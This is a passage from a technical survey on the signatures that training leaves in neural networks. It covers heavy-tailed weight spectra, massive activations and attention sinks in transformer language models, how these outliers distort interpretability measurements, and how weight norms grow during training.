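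The researchers fitted a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$, to such layers. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. AlexNet's three fully connected layers had exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. At 2.29, about 41% of the eigenvalues above any point in the tail are above twice that value, compared with about 25% at 3.02. The researchers fitted 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language models of the time, and more than 80% of the exponents lay between 2 and 4. They speculated that every large, well-trained network would have heavy-tailed spectra. They called the effect heavy-tailed self-regularisation because they thought training restrained the network as a penalty on the weights would.

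The copying matrix of Tracr's `frac_prevs` model resembles the sixth phase, but its zero singular values come from the program, not from a penalty on large weights.

### Shuffling the entries

To test where a heavy tail comes from, one can randomly permute the entries of a trained matrix and recompute the spectrum. Permuting doesn't change the histogram of the weights or the average eigenvalue. The tail will mostly survive if it came from a few very large weights, and disappear if it came from how the weights are arranged.

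In the example above, shuffling the entries destroys the learned pattern, leaving only a tiny increase in their variance, and the largest eigenvalue drops from 3.375 to about 2.26. Trained networks generally behave like this. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) describes it as well established that modern trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed entries. A weight histogram, such as the one Gupta and colleagues offer for InterpBench, therefore can't detect the heavy tail in the spectrum.

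A large eigenvalue survives shuffling if a single entry is big enough to produce it on its own. By the same formula, that entry must be about 39 standard deviations in a 768 by 3,072 matrix, or about 11 in a 64 by 256 matrix. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) connects such entries with over-fitting in networks that grok, meaning that their test accuracy jumps long after they have memorised their training examples. When training continued much longer, test accuracy eventually collapsed, and outliers that survive shuffling appeared at that point. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calls these outliers "Correlation Traps" and uses them as a warning sign.

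Compiled matrices fail the shuffling test in an extreme way. The `frac_prevs` copying matrix has only one non-zero entry, so shuffling its entries doesn't change its spectrum. This would be very unusual in a natural model.

### Eigenvalues that repel each other less

Since the entries are not heavy-tailed, an explanation has to produce a heavy tail from ordinary-sized weights. Hodgkinson and colleagues start from a property of random matrices called eigenvalue repulsion. In an unstructured random matrix, two eigenvalues are rarely very close together, because the probability of a set of eigenvalues includes a factor $|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|$ for every pair. They weaken this factor to

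$$\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|^{\kappa/M},$$

where $M$ is the number of eigenvalues and $\kappa$ is a new parameter. When $\kappa$ grows without limit, the result is the Marchenko–Pastur law. When $\kappa$ stays finite, there is no upper edge, and the tail gets heavier as $\kappa$ shrinks. They call the result the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution, after a model from physics in which the eigenvalues are particles that repel each other less at high temperature.

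Training could weaken the repulsion by adding structure to a matrix. Repulsion is strong when the eigenvectors point in completely random directions, and structure limits which directions they can take. Hodgkinson and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ for square matrices with one row for each pair of a training example and a network output. With 100 examples and 10 outputs, an unstructured symmetric matrix has $\kappa=1{,}000$. This falls to about 9 if the matrix links outputs only within the same example, and to about 10 if the eigenvectors are products of one set for examples and another for outputs. A diagonal matrix has $\kappa=0$.

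They then extended the result to weight matrices by assuming that the final layer is the best possible fit to the features it receives. The predicted tail is a power law with an exponential cut-off. They fitted the distribution to a small version of AlexNet, trained with different batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). The fitted $\kappa$ ranged from infinity for the random-like spectra down to 0.001. The family covered all the phases, although the separate spikes needed an extra assumption about correlations in the data. The model shows that structure is enough to produce a tail, but it doesn't predict $\kappa$ from the training recipe, so someone still has to fit it for a real network.

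### A score from the final layer

Researchers have long used spectra to guess how good a network is without seeing its data. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, looked for a statistical reason why this works. They treated everything before the final layer as a fixed set of features. For those features, they calculated how probable the correct training answers are, averaged over all possible final layers with bell-curve weights. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, and lower is better. If the final layer fits the training answers exactly with the smallest possible weights, the terms that depend on the data are the same for every model trained on that dataset. What remains depends only on the final weight matrix $W$:

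$$F(W)=\frac{r}{2m}\operatorname{Tr}(W^{\top}W)-\frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^{\top}W)+\frac12\log\frac{2\pi}{r}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs and $r$ sets how strongly the calculation favours small weights. The eigenvalues in this formula do not need dividing by $N$. The first term grows with the sum of the eigenvalues, and the second falls as their product grows. Choosing the $r$ that minimises $F$ gives

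$$F(W)=\frac{1+\log 2\pi}{2}+\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

The arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal. Four eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio of arithmetic to geometric mean of 1, while 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 3 have the same arithmetic mean but a ratio of about 2. So despite the paper's title, an even spectrum scores better than a heavy-tailed one. Wilson and colleagues explain that a random matrix would score very well but would not fit the training data. Among the matrices that do fit it, those closest to the Marchenko–Pastur law score best. Very small eigenvalues also affect the score strongly, because they lower the geometric mean.

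They tested the score on published models. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.71 between the score and accuracy for a large set of image classifiers from the torchvision library. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models, with accuracy measured by how well they predict the last word of a passage. For six Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with 2 to 397 billion parameters, it was −0.77 on a test of hard multiple-choice questions. All three correlations are negative, as expected, since low free energy should go with high accuracy. The language model results are weak evidence because, with six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. Bigger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, and the derivation doesn't strictly allow comparisons between models with final layers of different widths.

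The score failed for vision transformers (correlation 0.14) and for image models that use dropout before the final layer (0.00). Dropout switches off random activations during training, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that it stops complex correlations from forming in the weights. The fitted power-law exponent, which Martin and Mahoney had emphasized, did worse than the score in the main test. Within single families of image models without dropout, the exponent's correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.30 to 1.00.

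The over-fitting experiments trained ResNet image classifiers for 200 passes over their training data. The networks fitted almost all the training examples after about 20 passes, and their test loss later began to rise. Wilson and colleagues described the spectra with the HTMP distribution plus a second parameter $\beta$, which sets where the tail cuts off. The ratio $\kappa/\beta$ fell steadily during training. Test loss was lowest when the ratio passed its theoretical optimum, and the networks over-fitted after that. In the Pythia models the ratio was close to its optimum from early on, while $\kappa$ rose and the test loss kept falling. At a fixed $\beta$, a larger $\kappa$ makes the tail heavier, the reverse of the 2025 convention, which fixes the scale differently.

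Part of the agreement for the ResNets is built into the method. In the simplest version of the theory, $\kappa/\beta$ is proportional to the average eigenvalue, and its optimal value is proportional to $1/r$. The researchers set $r$ to one over the average eigenvalue when the test loss was lowest, so the ratio must equal its optimum at that moment. When they calculated $r$ from the current weights instead, the free energy correlated very poorly with the test loss of the image models. They acknowledge that $r$ needs tuning after the fact, so nobody can yet use the ratio to decide when to stop training.

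### Noise, step size and data

One explanation for the tail is multiplicative noise. Each update uses a random batch of examples, so the same weight can grow after one batch and shrink after another. A simplified version is

$$w_{t+1}=a_tw_t+b_t,$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ vary randomly from step to step. Suppose the size of $a_t$ is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. Two typical steps multiply the weight by 0.75, so it usually shrinks, but a run of 1.5s occasionally makes it very large. The mathematician Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that such a process has a power-law tail. The chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the number that makes the average of $|a_t|^{\mu}$ equal to 1. In this example $\mu=1$, so weights twice as large are half as common.

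The effect of batch size is the strongest support for this account. Small batches are noisier, and when Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers in their small AlexNet changed gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that the current theory predicts heavy tails in the individual weights, whereas researchers have measured them in the eigenvalues. They leave open whether a similar process could act on the spectrum directly.

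Large steps might create a tail without noise. An update is a matrix, often with a few dominant directions. If the step size times the update's largest singular value is well above the threshold of 39 standard deviations, a single update can push an eigenvalue out of the bulk of a 768 by 3,072 matrix, even if it uses the whole dataset. This would explain an outlier, but a smooth tail would need many updates of different strengths in different directions. The batch-size experiment can't separate the two explanations, because batches of 2 give 250 times as many updates per pass over the data as batches of 500. Training on the whole dataset at every step, with several step sizes, would be a more direct test.

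The tail could also come from the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, note that natural images have power-law statistics. In photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, the strength of brightness variations fell as a power of their spatial frequency, so the images had similar statistics at every scale. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks learn such correlations, and connect this with the change in weight spectra during training. Hodgkinson and colleagues also prove that a heavy tail in the data's correlations carries over to a network's features if nothing else produces a heavier one.

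The training data can't be the only cause, because networks trained on the same images have different exponents. Martin and Mahoney fitted exponents to the final layers of several image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The exponent was 3.02 for AlexNet, 3.54 for ResNet50 and 2.09 for VGG16. It was 3.03 for a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. The images and the size of the final layer were the same for both versions of VGG16, so something else in the training must have changed the tail.

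Training on random labels tests whether a heavy tail reflects something worth learning. Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet on small photographs with shuffled labels, so the network could only memorise them. The HTMP distribution still fitted its weights very well. A good fit therefore doesn't require a network that has learned to classify new images. The data could still be a cause, because the images kept their natural statistics.

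### Different optimisers, different spectra

A training signature is most useful if it appears under every ordinary way of training. One obvious thing to vary is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps down the gradient. Adam also rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, and AdamW adds a separate pull on the weights towards zero. Muon treats the update as a matrix and makes all its singular values roughly equal, so strong and weak directions move by similar amounts.

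Muon produces flatter spectra in the weights too. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares the two optimizers on transformers, averaging results over ten random starts. From the start of training, the weights trained with Muon had more even singular values than those trained with Adam, in the MLPs and in the query and key matrices.

The optimiser's effect on the spectrum depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) measures stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The random 768 by 3,072 matrix in the example above has a stable rank of about 341, and adding the single learned pattern lowers it to about 228. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the stable rank collapsed with AdamW, while Muon preserved it. In a small vision transformer, it did not collapse with either optimiser.

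According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), the weight spectrum stays flat when the largest directions cannot dominate each update. In one experiment, Muon equalised only the largest singular values of the update. The spectrum stayed stable, and the model was ahead of one trained with AdamW early in training, but it later fell behind even one trained with a version of SGD. A flat spectrum therefore does not guarantee a good model. In *HTMuon* (2026), two small language models did better when an approximate form of Muon left the update's singular values slightly uneven than when the values were exactly equal. HTMuon goes further and deliberately makes the updates heavier-tailed.

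Other training choices matter too. Wilson and colleagues trained their ResNets without dropout or data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) because these might prevent clear heavy tails. They also compared older and newer published ResNet weights. With the older weights, accuracy always fell as the final layer's squared norm rose, a correlation of −1.00. With the newer weights, the correlation was 0.50. They suggest that the newer weights are so finely tuned that they have become over-regularised.

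A heavy tail is therefore evidence of a particular kind of training, but its absence is only weak evidence that a network was hand-built or compiled. A test that required a heavy tail could reject a language model trained with Muon, even though that model is as much a trained network as one trained with AdamW.

### How much of the spectrum is random, and how many points a tail needs

Training often leaves much of the spectrum looking random. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports that in a trained network with three hidden layers, most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur law. The modified law has an extra adjustable parameter, which makes a good fit easier to get. Layers of the same network can also differ greatly. In one vision transformer, Berlyand and colleagues found a matrix with 73% of its spectrum in the random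 bulk that fitted the law badly, and another with 99.73% in the bulk that fitted it almost perfectly.

The bulk can look random and still be useful. Berlyand and colleagues tried to shrink the vision transformer by using the Marchenko–Pastur edge to choose which components to remove, then briefly retraining. With half the weights gone, its accuracy fell from 85.11% to 82.57%, compared with 81.67% when the smallest weights were deleted instead. With 70% gone, the two methods reached 71.53% and 67.44%, while a method that used the edge only as a guide and put some weights back reached 77.94%. The researchers concluded that the edge alone is too crude for separating signal from noise. A weak pattern can be important to the network and still fall below the threshold for an outlier.

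Power-law fits also need a lot of data. Other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look almost identical to a power law over the limited range of a real spectrum. Martin and Mahoney tested their fitting method on random matrices with known heavy tails and 1,000 eigenvalues each. It was accurate for very heavy tails, noticeably inaccurate for moderately heavy ones, and unreliable for lighter ones. They left out LeNet5's last layer because it has only ten eigenvalues.

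Small benchmark networks also have too few eigenvalues to estimate the exponent precisely. A 64 by 256 matrix has 64 eigenvalues, so its top tenth contains about six. The standard error of a fitted exponent is roughly $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. For a true exponent of 3 and six eigenvalues, the standard error is 0.8, and a 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6. Nearly all the exponents that Martin and Mahoney reported for image classifiers fall inside that range. The top tenth of a matrix with 4,096 eigenvalues contains about 410, which reduces the standard error to 0.1.

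Outliers are easier to detect than tails in small matrices. For a random 64 by 256 matrix, the largest eigenvalue varies by only about $0.05\sigma^2$ around an edge at $2.25\sigma^2$. Without fitting a curve, you can compare a trained matrix's largest eigenvalue with those of, say, 1,000 shuffled copies of the same matrix. This can show that the weights have a learned arrangement, but not that the tail follows a power law.

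## Why do trained transformers produce massive activations?

Massive activations appear only when the network processes an input, whereas you can compute a weight spectrum without running the network. In many language models, massive activations appear for every input.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them and loosely defined them as activations in the residual stream whose size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. The paper's main example is LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta. For a short sentence, the output of one of its middle layers contained about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. The four largest had sizes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These were in two residual stream dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and at two positions, the first token and the first full stop or line break.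 They appeared suddenly in the output of layer 2, stayed almost constant until layer 30, and then shrank.

The dimensions and tokens where massive activations occur differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, in dimensions 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". The largest activation in Mixtral-8x7B was 7,100, compared with a median of 0.3.

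In 2021, researchers found a similar pattern in BERT and GPT-2, where a few dimensions had unusually large values. Some of GPT-2's activations reached 3,000. Later work on larger models defined an outlier dimension as one with large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single number at a particular token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained the massive activations.

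### A constant that the network needs

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations matter by changing them in the layer of LLaMA2-7B where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity (a perfect model scores 1, and higher is worse) and lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not hurt performance. Neither did replacing the massive activations with their average over 100 texts, which left perplexity at 5.47.

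The values therefore matter, but they contain almost no information about the text. The largest averaged 2,557 over the 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as a bias term, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input is.

The network uses this constant mainly in attention. A head must attend to something even when no token has useful information, which is why Tracr gives its start marker a default score. Trained transformers usually rely on an attention sink for this purpose, a token that receives a large share of the attention in many heads regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, attention from layer 3 onwards concentrated on the two tokens with massive activations.

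Normalisation turns the massive activations into values an attention head can use. The LLaMA models use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations at the first token average −1,277.5 and −787.8, in a vector of 5,120 entries. The vector's root mean square is about 21, so the two large entries become about −61 and −38, and a typical entry of 0.4 becomes 0.02. This removes almost everything specific to the token and leaves nearly the same vector for every text.

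Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, measured how attention heads in LLaMA2-7B use the sink token's vector. Before the key matrix is applied, this vector is roughly at right angles to those of ordinary tokens. Afterwards, the sink's key has a cosine similarity of about −0.55 with ordinary tokens' keys. The query matrix maps ordinary tokens to queries that have a similarity of about 0.50 with the sink's key and about −0.20 with ordinary tokens' keys. The sink's vector also lies in directions where the value matrix has singular values close to zero, so the head copies almost nothing from it. The head can therefore attend mostly to the sink and leave the residual stream nearly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sink's vector with a stored average, the model performed just as well.

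If the network needs a constant in attention, supplying one should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which every position could attend to. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. Adding a special sink token to the start of the text did not remove them.

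### How one layer creates them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through several LLaMA and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, and the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first and rarely did so elsewhere. The other 113 were mostly rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they produce massive activations in the same way.

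An early MLP then amplifies the result. In these models the MLP has two input matrices instead of one:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ for large positive $x$ and close to zero for large negative $x$. Multiplying two quantities that both grow with the input makes the output grow with its square. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output dimensions with massive activations all respond to nearly the same input direction. A token that points in that direction sets off all of them together, in fixed proportions.

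Massive activations persist in the residual stream because later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same dimensions. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers cancel them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in the second layer starts the massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same kind of sudden jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. They also found that the normalisation before the MLP in that layer contributes. Its learned scales are large in the dimensions where the first token's vector is concentrated, so that vector comes out much larger than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP does most of the amplification, and the normalisation affects how large it is.

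Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single input dimension. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is dimension 894. For one random sequence of five tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 there after normalisation, the other four had values between −0.8 and 1.0, and no other dimension of the first token exceeded 2 in size. If one input dimension has a large value $x$, the output is approximately

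$$y\approx x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the direction that neuron $j$ writes to, and $\alpha_j$ depends only on the weights. For dimension 894, a single neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$, and it writes almost entirely to the dimensions with massive activations. Mao and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the MLP random numbers. When they put the largest number in dimension 894, the output contained values of up to about 400. When they put it in dimension 0 or 1742, no massive activations appeared.

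Mao and colleagues found a dimension of this kind in all six models they examined, which came from four families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They dispute one step in the account from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who treat SiLU as if it left its input unchanged. When Mao's group compared the vectors before and after SiLU, the cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, where the approximation roughly holds, but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The approximation failed in five of the six models. The two accounts still agree on the main point, that one early MLP responds roughly quadratically to a fixed feature of its input.

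An intervention in LLaMA-3.2-1B suggests that the single dimension does not fully explain why the first token becomes an attention sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote the token's value in dimension 894 and measured how much attention it received in the next layer. Attention fell from its normal 89% to about 46% when the value was −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5. Ordinary tokens have values in that range without becoming sinks, so the first token's other dimensions must also contribute. They also do not explain why the effect develops in a particular dimension during training.

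### When they appear during training

A network with random weights has no massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) used public checkpoints of nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to track these activations through training. For each layer, they divided the largest activation by the median.

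In the middle layers, this ratio rose quickly at first, then increasingly slowly, and was still rising at the end of training. In the first and last few layers, it often peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then fell. A curve with five adjustable parameters fitted both patterns, explaining an average of 98% of the variation across 188 layers.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five parameters from architectural features such as width, depth and number of heads. Their predictions explained 85% of the variation in the level at which the ratio settles in layers held out for testing, but only 6% for the parameter that mostly determines the timing of the peak. The 85% may overstate how well the method would work on new models, because all the layers came from nine models in one family, and a held-out layer probably had neighbours from the same model in the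 training set.

The most useful predictor was the number of attention heads relative to the width, with fewer, larger heads giving a higher ratio. A controlled experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues supports this. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, and the largest activation grew from 291 to 3,818 as they increased the size of each head from 8 to 128 dimensions. They suggest that a larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others.

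Massive activations also tend to be larger, relative to the median, in larger models. At the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest Pythia model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times in the largest. The smallest model does not meet the usual definition of massive activations, although it clearly has the same kind of spike. So a very small network without massive activations could easily be an ordinary trained one.

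The task a model is trained on also affects whether it develops massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined three image models of the same size and found massive activations in two of them, CLIP and DINOv2. The third, MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, instead had one dimension with large values at every position.

One possible cause of massive activations is that gradients concentrate at the first token. Many later positions attend to this token, so their gradients all flow back through its value vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) builds on earlier work suggesting this explanation. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, adding a gate that can switch off a head's output reduced the attention sink, the amplified gradient and the massive activations together. This fits the explanation, but the gate changes all three at once, so the experiment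 can't show which one causes the others.

### A link to adversarial robustness

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different benefit, adversarial robustness, which means that small input changes chosen to fool the network do not change its answer. A ReLU neuron with weights 0.1 and 1 and no bias outputs 0.3 for the input (0, 0.3), and lowering the second number by 0.3 switches it off. For the input (100, 0.3) it outputs 10.3, so the second number would have to fall by 10.3 to switch it off. In the same way, a very large activation can keep many neurons far from the point where they switch on or off, which makes the network's response to small changes simpler.

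Large activations appeared at about the same time as robustness during the training of a small MLP on handwritten digits, image classifiers, a small GPT on Shakespeare, and the Pythia models. In the Shakespeare model, setting the four largest activations to zero reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%. Setting four random activations to zero reduced it only to 57%.

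This experiment does not distinguish a loss of robustness from general damage. Zeroing these activations also reduced the Shakespeare model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, and a badly damaged model may well change its predictions more easily. Replacing the activations with their averages would be a fairer test, since that removes their variation but keeps their constant part. The mathematical argument also covers only fully connected networks with residual connections, without attention or normalisation.

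The large activations in the digit classifier and in LLaMA2-7B may also be different phenomena. Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the three largest activations, whether or not they met the usual threshold. In the digit classifier, the positions of the large values depended on the digit, so they carried information about the input. In LLaMA2-7B, the values are nearly constant across inputs.

### Models that train well without them

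Massive activations would be a reliable sign of training if every well-trained transformer had them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their 7-billion-parameter model's recipe at a time. The table shows each variant's perplexity, share of heads with a strong attention sink, and largest activation. The standard model normalises the input of each block (an attention layer or an MLP) but not its output.

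| Version of the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalises each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalises each block's output, and only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squashes each number separately instead of normalising the vector | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
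| No weight decay (pull of the weights towards zero) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Several versions have activations 7 to 40 times smaller than the standard model's and predict text equally well. Changing the normalisation removes most of the massive activations but leaves the sinks, so sinks do not require them. Shi and colleagues describe sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which may be true of standard models but is not true of transformers in general. The last row is harder to explain because few heads had a sink, yet the largest activation was ten times its usual size. If massive activations existed only to create sinks, both should have fallen.

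Gates have also reduced massive activations in larger training runs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. When a head has nothing useful to add, the gate can shrink its output to near zero, so the head doesn't need to attend to a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, the gates lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. A single gate shared by all the heads also reduced the activations, but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

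Changing the softmax can also reduce the attention sink on the first token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes models with 124 million parameters in which each head can put attention on an extra option that stands for no token. The first token's share of attention fell to 0.5%. Two versions that had only a gate kept the sink, so not every gate removes it.

A trained model may still depend on massive activations that it could have learned to do without. Shi and colleagues masked dimensions of the first token's vector before attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, starting from layer 7. Masking the 10% of dimensions with the largest normalisation scales raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%. Masking all dimensions reduced it to 37.9%.

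Massive activations are characteristic of transformers trained at sufficient scale with ungated softmax attention and normalisation only at the input of each block. Their presence is good evidence of that kind of training, since there is no reason for the known hand-written and compiled networks to produce a near-constant value thousands of times the median. A network without them may still have been trained that way, so their absence is weak evidence, especially now that developers have good reasons to remove them. For example, large outliers make it harder to store activations in low-precision formats.

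### How they distort measurements

A few huge numbers can dominate any statistic that adds up squares or products, such as cosine similarity. If two first-token vectors from LLaMA2-13B both have the usual values of −1,277.5 and −787.8, and their other 5,118 entries have size 1 and opposite signs, their cosine similarity is still 0.995. Averaging over 100 positions does not solve the problem, because the two large entries are still about −12.8 and −7.9. If the other entries have size 1 at each position and vary independently around zero, the averages for two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

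Sun, Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of GPT-2 in which a few dimensions dominated several standard measures of similarity between representations. A high similarity between two models, or between two texts in one model, may therefore only show that both have the same constant.

Reconstruction error has a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers judge it partly by how closely it rebuilds the original activations. In the LLaMA2-7B example with 40,000 numbers, the four largest contribute about 10.1 million to the sum of squares. The rest contribute less than 0.4 million, based on the sizes that Sun, Chen and colleagues report. An autoencoder that reproduced only the four constants would account for at least 96% of the sum. A 5% error in the largest number alone would add about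 17,000 to the squared error, more than replacing the smallest 36,000 numbers with zeros would.

Leaving out the first token helps in models where massive activations occur only at that token. It isn't enough for LLaMA2-7B, which also has them at the first full stop or line break. Fahradyan and colleagues found unusually large activations at every token in the Pythia models, so the affected dimensions need separate treatment in those models. Reporting the error with and without those dimensions would show how much they contribute to a good score.

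Attention patterns are misleading for a related reason. A head can put 80% of its attention on the first token and still move very little information from it if that token's value vector is close to zero. Multiplying each attention proportion by the size of the corresponding value vector gives a better estimate of how much the head moves from each token.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion about the MLP that writes massive activations. Setting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero destroys the model, so a circuit search would mark that MLP as essential. With mean ablation the model works as before, and the search could discard it. Replacing the activations with their values on another text should give nearly the same result as mean ablation, because the values hardly change between texts. The model depends on these nearly constant values, but they do not help it tell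 one input from another, so both conclusions are correct answers to different questions.

The effect of mean ablation also depends on which positions the mean covers. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has massive activations, so averaging over 100 positions turns −1,277.5 into about −12.8. Using that average at every position would remove 99% of the constant from the first token and give every other token a value about 32 times the median size. The mean therefore has to be taken separately for each position. Even a per-position mean would mix massive and ordinary values in LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations also occur at the first full stop, which can come anywhere.

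## How do weight and activation norms grow?

The norm of a transformer's weights grows during training, and when the trained model processes a text, the norm of its residual stream grows from one layer to the next. Both norms are the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

### Steps at right angles

Some weights feed directly into a normalisation that cancels their scale. For example, some recent language models normalise the query and key vectors in each attention head, so doubling the query weights has no effect on the output. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, derived how gradient descent changes such weights. Let $L$ be the loss and $w$ the weight vector. If $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every positive number $c$, then the derivative of $L(cw)$ with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c=1$ this gives

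$$\nabla L(w)\cdot w=0,$$

so the gradient is at right angles to $w$. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=\|w_t\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2.$$

The weight vector $w=(3,4)$ has squared norm 25. A step of length 1 at right angles to it gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose squared norm is 26. The extra length does not reduce the loss. It appears because the optimiser moves in a straight line when the only useful change is a rotation.

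When the loss doesn't depend on the scale of $w$, its gradient is inversely proportional to the norm of $w$, so under plain gradient descent the norm grows only as about the fourth root of the number of steps. Adam rescales the gradient to keep the step length roughly constant, so the norm grows as about the square root of the number of steps. Weights whose scale does matter can grow in the same way, because a noisy gradient is usually nearly perpendicular to a weight vector with millions of entries.

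Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the encoder weights of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model from Google, at 104 checkpoints. The norm grew as the square root of the number of training steps, $t$, and grew faster in later layers. T5's learning-rate schedule would allow growth as fast as $e^{\sqrt t}$ if the updates pointed along the weights, but would give $\sqrt t$ if they were at right angles to the weights. The cosine similarity between updates and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to near zero, which fits the right-angle explanation. The weight norms of smaller transformers also grew during training, even with the usual amounts of weight decay.

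### The balance with weight decay

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. It removes more from a long vector than from a short one, so it eventually cancels the growth. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated the balance point for AdamW, assuming that noise dominates the gradients. Each step adds about $\eta^2C$ to the squared norm of a vector with $C$ entries, so

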